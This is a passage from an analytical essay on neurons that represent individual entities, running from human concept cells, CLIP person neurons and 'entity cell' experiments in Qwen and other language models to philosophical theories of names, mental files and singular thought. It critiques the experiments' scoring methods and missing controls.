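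Of the 51 consistent units, 38 responded to people, 6 to landmarks, 5 to animals such as spiders, seals and horses, and 2 to types of food. Two pictures of spiders need not show the same spider, so the animal units seem to respond to kinds rather than to individual animals. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues said they were not claiming that any neuron codes for just one thing. They could show each patient only about 90 pictures per session, and finding one that activated a cell in so little time suggests that other, untested pictures would activate it too. Four of the five researchers repeated the point in a 2008 paper whose title describes the coding as sparse but not "grandmother-cell".

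A rough calculation with the 2005 figures also shows that no single cell can be the only one for its subject. A unit that responded at all did so to 2.8 percent of the pictures on average, so the share of all units that responded to a typical picture was

$$\frac{132}{993} \times 0.028 \approx 0.004.$$

This part of the brain has roughly a billion neurons, so the same share would mean that millions of neurons respond to each picture. That estimate is probably too high, because many units combine several neurons and the researchers chose pictures that had already produced a response. But even if the share were a thousand times smaller, thousands of neurons would respond to Halle Berry.

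### Person neurons in CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described similar neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Some CLIP neurons respond to the same person in photographs, drawings and pictures of the person's written name.

These neurons also respond to related subjects. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a Donald Trump neuron that also responds, more weakly, to Mike Pence, his first vice president. The researchers found no neuron specifically for Jennifer Aniston, the actress for whom the 2005 study had found one in a human brain, but CLIP has a neuron for the television series *Friends* that responds to her. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP's Barack Obama neuron also responds to Michelle Obama, and its Jesus neuron to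 crosses and crowns of thorns.

Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responds both to images of Spider-Man and to the word "spider". A fictional individual and a kind share this neuron because they are associated. Similarly, the features closest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet were linked to San Francisco rather than to other bridges.

### How to find a neuron for Obama

In April 2026, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues looked for neurons that stand for one entity in seven language models. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, they define an entity cell as an MLP neuron that responds to inputs about one entity and writes a vector that represents that entity. They treat the neuron as an access point, which only has to put the model into a state from which later layers can retrieve facts about the entity. The neuron doesn't have to contain those facts itself.

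Single neurons are a more reasonable place to search than their reputation suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 MLP neurons account almost completely for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. This explanation is about as compact as one that uses SAE features. Like Yona and colleagues, they measured each neuron's activation before the MLP mixes the neurons' outputs. Measuring after the mixing made the explanations about 100 times larger.

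Yona and colleagues chose 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions based on Wikidata. They wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Since some neurons are much more active than others in general, they converted each activation *a* into a *z*-score:

$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over 399 generic prompts. A *z* of 4 means that the activation is four standard deviations above the neuron's usual level. They then gave each neuron a stability score, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

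$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}.$$

The mean and standard deviation in this formula are taken over the prompts about one entity. A neuron scores high if it is far from its usual level and stays there whichever attribute the prompt mentions. A weaker neuron can match a stronger one if it is more consistent. For example, a neuron with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 64/2 = 32, and one with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 16/0.5 = 32. For each entity, the neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the candidate entity cell.

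The squaring removes the sign, so a neuron that is unusually inactive for an entity can score as highly as one that is unusually active. A bigger problem is the number of prompts. The template list has 100 attributes, but Yona and colleagues name as a limitation that they used only two prompts per entity, which can make the results for single entities unstable. With two values, the score becomes

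$$S = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2}{2\,|z_1 - z_2|}.$$

A neuron with *z*-scores of 10 and 6 gets 32, while one with *z*-scores of 1.005 and 0.995 gets 200, even though it is hardly more active than usual. Qwen2.5-7B, the main model in the study, has over half a million MLP neurons. If their *z*-scores were independent random noise, hundreds of neurons would score above 200 on any two prompts. Real activations are not pure noise, but the top-ranked neuron for an entity may still rank first by chance, so the evidence that it represents the entity has to come from the tests that follow the ranking.

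### Layers 0 to 5

In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99 percent of the entities. The two exceptions were *Power* and *Saw*, whose top neurons were in layers 22 and 27. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that the model forms an entity's identity early. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) also points to early MLP layers. It traced where models process 100 entities and found that disabling MLP components there did more damage than disabling attention.

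However, the way the score is calculated may favour early layers. "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" differ only in one word before the name. In the first layers, attention has moved little information from that word to "Trump", so most neurons should have nearly the same activation in both prompts, whatever they respond to. This gives them small standard deviations and therefore high scores.

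The published map of all 200 entities supports this suspicion for the first layer. The top neuron is in layer 0 for 16 entities, including *It*, *19*, "James VI and I" and "Republic of China 1912-1949". Many of these names end in a token that carries little information about the entity, such as "I" or a digit, and a neuron in layer 0 may be responding only to that token. None of the 16 passed the later suppression test. The effect can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the same score gives a broader and deeper spread of layers in other model families.

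### Suppressing a neuron

Yona and colleagues tested whether a candidate neuron matters by multiplying its activation by a factor α, which they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. They measured the model's recall on a scale where 1 is its normal level and 0 is its level when an unknown name replaces the entity's. At α = −3, recall about Barack Obama fell to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996.

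This is strong evidence that Obama's neuron doesn't stand for American presidents in general. If it did, suppressing it should also have affected how the model handles Trump.

The paper describes the result as evidence that the neuron is necessary for recall, but a negative factor does more than remove it. If the neuron normally adds *a* times *v* to the stream, the change amounts to

$$h + \alpha a v = (h + a v) - (1 - \alpha)\,a v.$$

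Setting α to 0 removes the neuron by subtracting its contribution once. Setting α to −3 subtracts that contribution four times, which would also cancel the contributions of three other neurons that wrote the same vector with the same strength. The model might therefore have several neurons for Obama, as the brain must have many for Halle Berry, and the test would still produce the reported drop.

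The researchers applied the test to all 200 candidates and called a neuron trustworthy if suppressing it caused a substantial loss for its entity without disrupting the model. By this criterion, 131 passed. The checks listed in the appendix don't include a similar entity as a control for each neuron, so the Obama and Trump comparison can't be generalized to all 131.

### One neuron in place of a name

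The injection test works in the other direction. It starts with a question such as "Who is the spouse of X?", in which the letter X replaces the name. The researchers set the model's state at X to an average over many entities, which should tell the model that X is some entity without telling it which one. They then set the candidate neuron to

$$m + \alpha\,(v - m),$$

where *m* is its average activation over entities and *v* is now its activation for Obama. With α = 1, the neuron behaves as it does for Obama's name, and larger values exaggerate the difference. If the model now answers "Michelle", the neuron has supplied enough to identify Obama.

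The 131 trustworthy neurons gave 262 questions, two for each entity. Even with the real name in place, the model had the first token of a right answer among its top five predictions for only 109 of them. The injection results cover these 109:

| State at X | Questions with a right answer in the top five |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus another entity's neuron | 1.8% |
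| Average entity plus the right neuron | 63.3% |

The 109 questions concern 79 entities. A single neuron was enough for 41 of these entities, and using several top-ranked neurons raised the number only to 42. The single-neuron result is notable because a neuron can write only one vector, at varying strength, yet for these 41 entities that vector is enough to lead the model to answers about one entity and not another. A known-entity direction can't do this, because it is the same for every familiar name.

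The 63.3 percent figure is probably too high as an estimate of what happens naturally. Yona and colleagues tried nine values of α for each entity, from 1 to 200, and reported the best one. They acknowledge that this is optimistic and that a fixed value would be a better test. At 200, the neuron is also far outside its normal range. Since only the first token of the answer counts, a model that merely came closer to the right subject could get some credit.

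It would also help to know how similar the entities in the control were. Paris's neuron is an easier control for Obama than Trump's would be, because it should produce answers of the wrong type. Some facts about an individual also follow from its kind. A neuron for Texan cities would be enough to answer which country Dallas is in, but not who its mayor is. The 63.3 percent would be more informative if it were broken down by whether a question requires a particular individual or only a fairly narrow kind.

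### Obama, the FBI and Paris under other names

An entity cell should be the same whichever name a text uses for the entity. Yona and colleagues repeated the search with misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama", with "FBI" and its full form, and with "Paris" in several scripts. Most variants of Obama's name led to the same neuron, number 10941 in layer 2. The two forms of the FBI's name also shared a neuron, as did the versions of "Paris". The researchers conclude that the neurons provide access to a canonical identity, a single internal identity that the model reaches from any of an entity's names.

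This result is hard to explain if the neurons only respond to particular strings of letters, because "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" end in different tokens, as do the versions of "Paris" in different scripts. It is also a stricter test than checking whether mentions of one entity cluster together in the model's hidden states, because the same neuron has to rank first every time.

But these are three well-known examples, and all the variants are other forms of a name, not descriptions such as "the 44th president of the United States". A response to translations also doesn't show that a neuron stands for an individual rather than a kind, since a neuron for suspension bridges could respond to the term in several languages.

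### Weak results outside one model family

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model trained further to follow instructions, had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the suppression test. The replication is limited because the two versions share most of what they learned in their original training.

Qwen3-8B, a later model in the same family, also had its top neurons in early layers, but interventions had weaker effects and only 42 entities passed a stricter filter. Results for models from other families were much weaker still. In this comparison, the researchers injected up to five neurons per entity and counted an injection as successful if the right answer's probability was at least 30 percent of its probability with the real name and clearly higher than under the two controls.

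| Model | Pass suppression, of 200 | Also pass injection | Share of all 200 | Variant names with the same neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% | Most of the examples |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% | 30% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% | 40% |

Of the four models, injection worked best in OLMo, but suppressing a neuron in that model also reduced recall about the control entity. In Llama and Mistral, injection failed for 35 of the 40 neurons that had passed the suppression test. A neuron can thus contribute to recall about an entity without being enough to identify it.

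Yona and colleagues suggest that the difference might come from Qwen's training data. They also note that ranking neurons one at a time can miss entities that a model represents with a combination of neurons. The second explanation fits other work on Llama 3.1 8B, in which Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that carry out steps such as getting from a city to its state. Steering these sets changed the model's answer. This is evidence for groups of neurons that carry out a step that applies to many cities, rather than for single neurons that stand for one entity.

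No independent replication of the entity-cell results seems to have appeared yet. The evidence that a single neuron can stand for a single entity comes mostly from one model, and in that model it covers fewer than half of a list of very popular entities.

### Madrid and Atlético de Madrid

The map of Qwen2.5-7B also contains some results that Yona and colleagues don't discuss. If each entity has its own cell, no two entities should share one, but three pairs do:

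| Layer and neuron | Entities | Pass suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, neuron 10473 | Madrid; Atlético de Madrid | Both |
| Layer 1, neuron 7726 | Japan; Empire of Japan | Both |
| Layer 2, neuron 17460 | Troy; Helen of Troy | Troy only |

Japan and the Empire of Japan might count as one country at different times, but Madrid and a football club are different entities, as are Troy and Helen. The two names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers recorded activations at the end of the name. The shared neurons may therefore respond to the words "Japan", "Madrid" and "Troy", even when they are part of another entity's name.

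The suppression results fit this explanation for Troy. Suppressing its neuron impaired recall about the city, but didn't impair recall about Helen enough for her entry to pass. The neuron seems to stand for Troy, and the model presumably recalls facts about Helen in some other way. For Madrid, suppression impaired recall about both the city and the club, so the effect isn't specific to one entity.

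"Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam" show the opposite problem, since they have different top neurons in layer 1 although on most views they refer to the same man. PopQA treats them as separate entries, and "Jesus in Islam" could name a topic rather than a person. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the last word strongly influenced which neuron ranks first.

These cases undermine the claim that the top neuron always marks a canonical identity. They don't show that the neurons represent kinds, because Madrid and its football club are associated but aren't two members of some narrow kind. They also affect only a few entities. The other 194 each have a top neuron that no other entity on the list shares, and the results for the FBI and Paris show that the last word alone doesn't determine the top neuron.

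Names that can refer to several things raise a similar doubt. The map has one neuron each for "Georgia", "David", "Peter" and "Paul", and all four passed the suppression test. But "David" in a prompt like "The origin of David" could mean the biblical king, Michelangelo's statue or the first name. These prompts can't show that the neuron is specific to one David, unless the model treats one of them as the default. A fair test would use the same name in contexts that make clear which one is meant and check whether the neuron changes.

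### Cars, suits and birds

Many of the remaining entries are titles of films and television series, and some of these titles are common nouns, including *Cars*, *Suits*, *The Birds*, *The Fly* and *The Village*. The search used prompts such as "The origin of Cars", in which only the capital letter suggests a film. A model could just as well process the phrase as being about cars in general, so the top-ranked neuron might stand for the film, the kind or the word.

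All five of these entries passed the suppression test, which is supposed to identify neurons for individuals, but a neuron for a kind could pass it too. Suppose the neuron for *Cars* responds to cars as a kind. Suppressing it would leave the model with a poor representation of the word "Cars" in a question about the film's director, so the model would also be worse at recalling facts about the film.

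The map provides a small piece of evidence against this. The films *Alien* and *Aliens*, whose titles are the singular and plural of one noun, have different top neurons, in layers 3 and 1. A neuron for aliens as a kind ought to respond to both. But the neurons could still be responding to the titles as different strings rather than to the films.

The pass rates by category don't suggest that clear individuals have an advantage:

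| Category in the map | Entities | Pass suppression |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48 | 26 (54%) |
| Locations | 82 | 56 (68%) |
| Organisations | 6 | 4 (67%) |
| Other, mostly titles | 64 | 45 (70%) |

People are the clearest individuals on the list, but they have the lowest rate, and the titles have the highest. With so few entities, the difference could be due to chance or to the length of the names. Still, "Cars" and "Suits" did as well as Abraham Lincoln, which would be surprising if the test worked only for representations of individuals.

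The doubt about common nouns applies to only part of the list. It does not affect the results for Obama or Paris, because neither name is also an ordinary word for a kind. But the doubtful cases show that a neuron can meet the criteria for an entity cell when nobody has established that it represents an entity.

### The missing control with kinds

The same question arises for the method as a whole, because the score compares an entity with generic prompts rather than with similar entities. The generic prompts are fragments like "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and the baseline comes from their last token, here "in". A neuron that responds to any famous politician would activate far above this baseline at the end of Obama's name.

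Suppose that two neurons have these average *z*-scores, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each case:

| | Obama | Trump | Lincoln | Stability score for Obama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 128 |
| Neuron B | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 72 |

Neuron B separates Obama from the others much better, but neuron A scores higher and would become Obama's candidate entity cell. The numbers are invented, but the formula allows this result.

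The map gives some evidence that the top neurons don't stand for broad kinds. Its seven American presidents each have a different top neuron, as do all the American states on the list. If neurons for broad kinds regularly came first, the same ones should keep reappearing. But with only two prompts per entity, luck may decide which of many president neurons comes first for each president. Stronger evidence is that suppressing Obama's neuron hardly affected Trump, and that injecting the right entity's neuron worked where injecting another's did not. A neuron for a narrower kind, such as Democratic presidents since 1990, is harder to exclude.

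Yona and colleagues didn't test a set of kinds, so their study couldn't show that individuals are special even if every top neuron were perfectly specific. Prompts such as "The origin of violins" and "The purpose of suspension bridges" fit the same template, and a model can answer questions about violins as well as about Obama. If violins also have a stable early neuron, and suppressing it leaves the model unable to answer questions about violins but doesn't affect its answers about cellos, then these neurons are access points for familiar subjects of any sort. This outcome is quite likely, since the human recordings included cells for spiders and horses. If most individuals have such a neuron and equally familiar kinds do not, that would be the clearest structural difference between them so far.

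The control could also test whether individuals and their kinds depend on different neurons. In Lettvin's story, the patient can no longer think of his own mother but still understands what a mother is. To test a language model similarly, researchers would suppress the Golden Gate Bridge's neuron and ask what a suspension bridge is, then suppress the neuron for suspension bridges and ask about the Golden Gate Bridge. They should also run both tests on suspension bridges and bridges in general, since a narrow kind and a wider one might depend on different neurons too.

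## Philosophical accounts of singular concepts and what the findings say about them

Suppose someone ran the missing control and found that every familiar individual has its own neuron in a language model, while no kind does. That would be a structural difference, but it wouldn't show that the neuron for the Golden Gate Bridge is a singular concept, one about that particular bridge. Showing that would also require an account of what makes a concept singular, and philosophers have disagreed about this for more than a century.

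Some of the disagreement is about words. Bell (2023), in *Singular Thought*, argues that philosophers use the term "singular thought" for several distinct notions. Most of these philosophers accept an example that Bell takes from Robin Jeshion. Someone can think that the tallest yellow rose in the garden is lovely, or look at the rose and think "that is lovely". Only the first thought picks out the rose by a condition it meets.

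The words used to express or report a thought don't reliably show whether it is singular or general. A guest who says that the man drinking the martini in the corner is drunk may have a particular man in mind, although the sentence contains no name. In another of Bell's examples, Lucretia believes that all cats are evil, and her friend tells his cat, "Lucretia thinks you are an evil creature." The word "you" refers to the cat, but Lucretia doesn't know that her friend has a cat, so her belief is general. Similarly, a feature that is active on names could belong to a singular or a general concept.

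### Russell's description theory

Bertrand Russell narrowed his view of what people can think about directly. In a text from 1903, which Geirsson quotes in *Reclaiming Russellian Singular Thoughts*, he supposes that he is acquainted with Smith but not with Smith's wife. He can still think about her, because "Smith's wife" picks out whoever is married to Smith. By 1912, he held that people are acquainted only with things like the colours and shapes that make up the appearance of Smith or a table, and not with Smith or the table itself. "Common words, even proper names, are usually really descriptions," he wrote.

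Recanati (2009), in *Singular Thought*, explains this change with the example of Mont Blanc. A woman believes that Mont Blanc is 4,000 metres high. She then looks at a mountain, doesn't realise that it is Mont Blanc, and judges it to be lower than 4,000 metres. If both beliefs contained the mountain itself, she would believe and disbelieve the same thing, yet she isn't irrational. Russell's solution is that her beliefs are about "the mountain known as Mont Blanc" and "the mountain I am seeing", and she doesn't know that both descriptions fit the same mountain. Since people can make such mistakes about nearly any object, nearly all thought about individuals becomes descriptive on this view.

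Recanati considers this a major error. We can instead say that she thinks of the mountain in two ways, neither of which has to be a description. The description theory also fails to tie her thought to a particular mountain. If "that peak is below 4,000 metres" means that some peak with certain properties is below 4,000 metres, any peak with those properties could make it true.

Later versions of the theory are more flexible. John Searle proposed that a name goes with a cluster of descriptions, of which each speaker may know only some. Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, illustrates this with Aristotle, whom one speaker knows as Alexander's teacher and another as the most famous philosopher from Stagira. Let *F*ᵢ(*x*) be 1 if *x* has the *i*-th property in the cluster and 0 if it doesn't, and let *w*ᵢ be the weight of that property. Roughly, the name refers to the object with the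 highest score:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i F_i(x).$$

If language models work this way, the state for a name should be a sum of attributes. Several findings fit this prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues built small networks that represent individuals this way, and their probes could read attributes from the states of larger models. Wheeler goes further and claims that ChatGPT treats names much as Searle's theory describes. Probes are better evidence for this claim than Wheeler's evidence, which is weak because it consists of ChatGPT's own account of how it works out whether "Tom Jones" means the singer, the lyricist or the novel.

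Even so, a state can contain the Space Needle's attributes while something else makes it about the Space Needle. A biography contains many claims about its subject, and it is still about that person if some of them are wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he hadn't written, Anthropic's researchers treated this as an error about Karpathy. Searle's theory can agree, because one false attribute wouldn't outweigh the rest. But suppose that everything a model had stored under an obscure researcher's name were true of someone else. The description theory implies that the model's statements would be true statements about that other person. Most people would say they were false statements about the obscure researcher.

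Koch also asks, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, whether it is part of the meaning of "Barack Obama" that he became president in a certain year or won a certain share of the vote. Training text doesn't mark which facts fix a name's reference. Researchers can measure which attributes most affect a model's answers, but an attribute can have a large effect on answers without fixing reference.

### Kripke on names and natural kinds

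Saul Kripke argued against the description theory with cases of ignorance and error. Koch gives a similar example. Martha has lived in isolation for years, and the first thing she ever hears about Obama is that he was not born in the United States. She can repeat this claim, wonder whether it is true, and ask who Obama is. In each case she is thinking or talking about Obama, although her only belief about him is false.

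Searle's sum gives the wrong result in such cases. A speaker might believe only that Einstein was a physicist (weight 1) and that he invented the atomic bomb (weight 3). Einstein scores 1. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the bomb, scores 4 if that counts as inventing it. The speaker would therefore refer to Oppenheimer whenever he said "Einstein", which seems absurd.

In Kripke's alternative, people first attach a name to a thing, usually in its presence, as parents do with a baby. The name then passes from speaker to speaker, and each one refers to that thing because the chain of speakers leads back to it. A person who has picked up the name "Feynman" can refer to the physicist even if they can't tell him from Murray Gell-Mann. But a new speaker must intend to use the name as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started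 a new chain.

Kripke extended the account to words for natural kinds, such as "gold" and "tiger". People attach the word "gold" to samples of a metal, and it refers to whatever substance those samples are. Fool's gold looks like gold but isn't, and people could in principle discover that gold was never really yellow. So names and natural-kind words refer in much the same way, though names stand for individuals rather than kinds. "Suspension bridge" is less clearly a natural-kind term, since it seems to apply to anything built a certain way.

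The account is about language, so it predicts little about what goes on inside a speaker or a model. It doesn't predict an access point that survives renaming, like the neuron that Yona and colleagues found for both "FBI" and the agency's full name, because a person can use two names for one thing without realising it, and both names still refer to it. Similarly, Llama-2 7B often fails to group "Saski Baskonia" with "Taugrés", but both names still refer to the basketball team. Sharing a top neuron in Qwen also doesn't make "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid" refer to the same thing. A test with several names is useful for showing whether a model treats them as names for one thing, but it doesn't show what they refer to.

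Gareth Evans thought that Kripke had picked the wrong causal link. A name's reference can change without anyone intending it, as happened with "Madagascar", which once named part of mainland Africa. According to Koch's summary, Evans held that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. This brings stored information back into the account, but the source of the information determines the reference, not its accuracy. Most of what speakers associate with "Obama" could be false, and the name would still refer to Obama if he were the dominant source of that information.

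### Mental files

Descriptions and chains of use explain how a word refers to its object, while the mental-file account is about how a mind organises what it has learned. *Mental Files* (Goodman, 2024) traces the idea to philosophers of the 1970s such as Peter Strawson, who imagined a machine that keeps one card for each person or thing it has information about. If two cards turn out to be about the same individual, the machine copies everything from both onto a new card under both names and discards the old ones.

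A file does something that a list of beliefs can't. The philosopher Kent Bach remembers a boy called Dick Holloway, who was in his class at school and who said that the largest number is "infinity twelve". Written as separate beliefs, these are

$$\text{Classmate}(a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{InfinityTwelve}(b).$$

To conclude that a classmate said it, Bach needs the premise that *a* = *b*. Adding "*a* = *b*" to the list helps only if the *a* in this new belief is the same as the *a* in the old one, and similarly for *b*. Adding another belief that they are the same would raise the same problem. At some point, a mind has to treat two beliefs as being about one thing without a separate belief that they are, which it can do by storing both in one file.

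Facts about an individual should therefore be available together in a language model, whichever name is used. The entity cells in Qwen fit this expectation, but Llama-2 7B often gave different answers about an organisation under different names. The model may have two files for one organisation. This is no objection to the account, since people often have two files for one thing. Researchers could test for Strawson's merger by telling a model in the prompt that two names belong to one team, then checking whether facts it could recall only under one name become available under the other.

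Relations between two things are harder to assign to a file. If Dick Holloway lived three doors down from Kent Bach, does this fact go in Holloway's file, Bach's, or both? Goodman notes that the answer should affect behaviour, and that philosophers have rarely looked for evidence of such effects. Language models may provide some evidence. When Meng and colleagues edited a fact about the Space Needle, the change didn't carry over to the reversed sentence, as though the model stored the fact under whichever subject came first. Edits are an uncertain guide to how facts are stored, but this is the kind of evidence that would settle the question.

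### Why a neuron that opens many facts may not be a singular concept

An entity cell resembles a file in that it gives access to many facts without having to contain them. Recanati likewise thinks of a file as a container whose identity doesn't depend on what is in it. But he also holds that a file refers to whatever the thinker has the right relation to, such as seeing it or hearing about it from others, and that the file's contents don't determine this. In principle, someone could replace every piece of information in a file and it would still be about the same person.

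This is a problem for how researchers decide which person a neuron represents. In the injection test, Yona and colleagues counted a neuron as Obama's if it led the model to correct answers about him. Suppose that training on false text had linked this neuron to facts about Donald Trump. On Recanati's view, it could still be the core of an error-filled file on Obama. The injection test would assign it to Trump, because the test goes by which person the facts fit. The neuron's response to the name "Barack Obama" is a better sign of whom it is about, since a name is one way a file can be connected to its object.

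Jeshion thinks that everything with the structure of a file counts as a singular concept. In her view, information about an individual gathers in files only in singular thought, while descriptive thoughts occur separately. An example from Graeme Forbes supports this. Someone can believe that the official winner of the next election will be the candidate with the most votes without keeping a dossier on "the official winner", because there is no one in particular to keep it on.

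Goodman disagrees, because people sometimes keep track of whoever meets a description. For example, detectives may open a file on an unknown murderer and add to it for years. The file persists while its contents change, but the description "whoever committed this murder" still determines whom it is about. If Goodman is right, a neuron could be organised just like a file and still belong to a general concept. Goodman's view seems better to me, so finding files in a model wouldn't be enough to show that the model has singular concepts.

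Jeshion also holds that a mind opens a file on someone only if that person matters to its plans, feelings or motivations. This condition has no obvious counterpart in a language model. The models' clearest representations are of things mentioned often in their training data, but something can be mentioned often without mattering to the model.

Some versions of the file account don't require files. Goodman and Aidan Gray argue that the activity of treating pieces of information as being about one thing is what matters, and that there may be no container. Strawson also offered a second picture, a map on which a dot stands for each individual and lines connect the dots to properties and to one another. On this reading, the weak results for entity cells in Llama 3.1 8B don't show that the model lacks anything like files, since it might connect facts about Obama through a pattern spread over many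 neurons. This makes the account harder to refute, because there is no particular component to look for.

### Millikan on Mama, milk and mice

Ruth Millikan argued in the late 1990s that concepts of individuals, stuffs and real kinds, such as Mama, milk and mice, all have the same structure. One can learn something about any of these on one occasion and use it on another. A child who has found out that milk is good to drink can apply this to the next glass, and most of what she learns about her mother today will still hold tomorrow. For Millikan, having such a concept means being able to recognise the same thing again under varied conditions, so that one connects what one learns to the right thing, and this doesn't require a description that only that thing satisfies.

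This account predicts that a model will handle a familiar individual and a familiar real kind with the same mechanisms. It fits the findings better than the view that individuals are handled in a special way. The brain recordings included cells that responded to spiders as well as cells that responded to Halle Berry, and GPT-J gathered attributes for the Chromecast much as it did for Joe Montana. In Claude 3 Sonnet, cities needed to be about as frequent as animals, foods and chemical elements to get their own features. But most of this support comes from studies that didn't compare individuals with matched kinds, so they could have missed a difference.

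Millikan's account also suggests a different comparison, because she doesn't extend it to every class of things. Mice resemble one another for a reason, so what one learns from some mice tends to hold for others. Things that weigh more than a tonne have little else in common. If she is right, the important division in a model should separate its representations of mice and the Golden Gate Bridge from its representation of things that weigh more than a tonne. None of the studies of language models discussed so far tested this.

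Her view and Kripke's both show that whether a concept is singular is a separate question from whether its object is an individual. Goodman and Genone likewise allow that there may be singular thoughts about properties, which are themselves general. The possibilities look like this:

| | The concept reaches its object directly | The concept reaches its object through a condition |
|---|---|---|
| The object is an individual | The Golden Gate Bridge, by name | The longest bridge in the city |
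| The object is a kind | Gold, on Kripke's account | The kind of metal that most wedding rings contain |

A shared mechanism for names and kinds therefore doesn't show that a model represents individuals through descriptions. The model might represent both directly.

### Do the names in a model's output refer?

All of these accounts concern people, and it is disputed whether they apply to language models at all. The dispute has centred more on the words models output than on their internal features. For example, if a model writes "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937", has it produced a sentence about the bridge, or only something that looks like one?

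The best-known argument for the second answer comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They imagine a highly intelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. It may come to use "coconut" just as they do, but because it has never been on land, it can't connect the word to any coconut. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't know what the word means, and that a system trained only on text doesn't know what its words mean either. Bender and other colleagues later called language models "stochastic parrots" and pointed out that the models produce text without communicative intent.

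Koch replies that this is too strict. Martha couldn't pick Obama out of a crowd either, and she still refers to him. The people who wrote the training text belong to chains that lead back to Obama, so a model could refer to him by joining those chains. But Kripke requires a new speaker to intend to use the name as others do, and Koch assumes that language models have no intentions.

To get around this, Koch asks what the intention is for. People mostly use familiar names automatically, so once they have learned a name, it is enough that they don't intend to use it differently. When they first learn it, something has to ensure that their use continues the earlier use. Koch argues that an intention does this in people and training does it in language models, because training makes them apply words as the training text does. This is true of current models, but someone could train a system to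 deviate. The argument also covers only names the model has learned. If a model invents a paper and its author, the author's name has no chain of earlier uses behind it.

Koch writes that models apply words "in just the same way" as their training texts do. Green doubts this in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, because models learn from statistics about where words occur, which may be quite unlike how children learn, and they can't look at a beach ball and call it red. The objection is fair, but Koch doesn't need so strong a claim, since two people can learn a name in very different ways and still refer to the same person.

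Green's own, simpler argument starts from J. L. Austin's notion of a "phatic act", which is producing words as words of a language, in accordance with its grammar. Someone who doesn't know Swahili can do this with "Mbwa anabweka", and the words still mean that the dog barks. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of the same letters would not form words. Language models respond to grammar in great detail, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that the names they produce refer as names normally do. The lack of intent shows at most that the model doesn't mean anything *by* the words.

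One consequence is that "Aristotle" in a model's output may be ambiguous between the philosopher and the shipping magnate, as it is among people. Another, which Green doesn't draw, is that a name needs very little in order to refer. A simple program that fills names into grammatical templates would seem to pass the test too. If so, we can learn almost nothing about how a model represents things from the fact that its names refer to them.

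Wheeler also thinks that the output can be true or false, but denies that models join Kripke's chains. In training, he argues, posts on the internet serve only as data about sequences of words. Similarly, someone who counts how often "and" appears in books by Kant and A. J. Ayer isn't responding to what the two philosophers meant. He thinks the output gets its meaning from what the designers built the system to do. A thermostat that displays "70.3 F" gives the temperature without intending anything, because its makers designed it to.

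The analogy with counting seems weak to me, because a count of "and" can't be used to continue an argument by Kant, whereas training produces a system that keeps using "Kant" much as the people who wrote the text did. Wheeler accepts a broader version of Koch's claim, on which the meaning of the output depends on people having written the training text on purpose. They disagree mainly about whether designers or earlier speakers provide the link.

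Grindrod (2024) takes another approach in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, asking whether models' words are meaningful rather than whether models have anything like beliefs. Theories of how mental states get their content may well exclude models. But words can be meaningful because they belong to an existing language, so on this approach theories of linguistic content should decide the question. Grindrod applies two such theories, by Evans and Millikan. Evans distinguished the producers in a naming practice, who know the bearer of the name, from the consumers, who rely on the producers. On Grindrod's reading, a language model can't be a producer, but it can still use names meaningfully.

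I find it more plausible that names in a model's output refer than that they don't, because the opposing argument rests on a condition that people often fail to meet. This conclusion covers only words, though. Geirsson accepts that a chain of use can secure a name's reference but denies that this is enough for a singular thought. Suppose Bach mentions a new neighbour, Travis, who has just retired. A listener can now use the name to refer to Travis, but can think of him only as Bach's newly retired neighbour. By this standard, a language model could write at length about the Golden Gate Bridge and have only a general concept of it.

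### What internal evidence can and can't show

Koch, Wheeler and Grindrod all hold that a name's reference depends partly on earlier speakers, designers or a shared language, which are outside the model. Grindrod cites Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's point that, if so, looking inside an artificial system may not settle whether it means anything.

A thought experiment shows why. Imagine a distant planet whose internet happens to contain exactly the same text as ours, although the bridge that its inhabitants call the Golden Gate Bridge is a different one. Engineers on both planets train the same program on this text with the same random starting values. They get identical models. With *W* for everything inside a model, including its activations on every possible input, any measurement *m* gives the same result for both:

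$$W_1 = W_2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m(W_1) = m(W_2).$$

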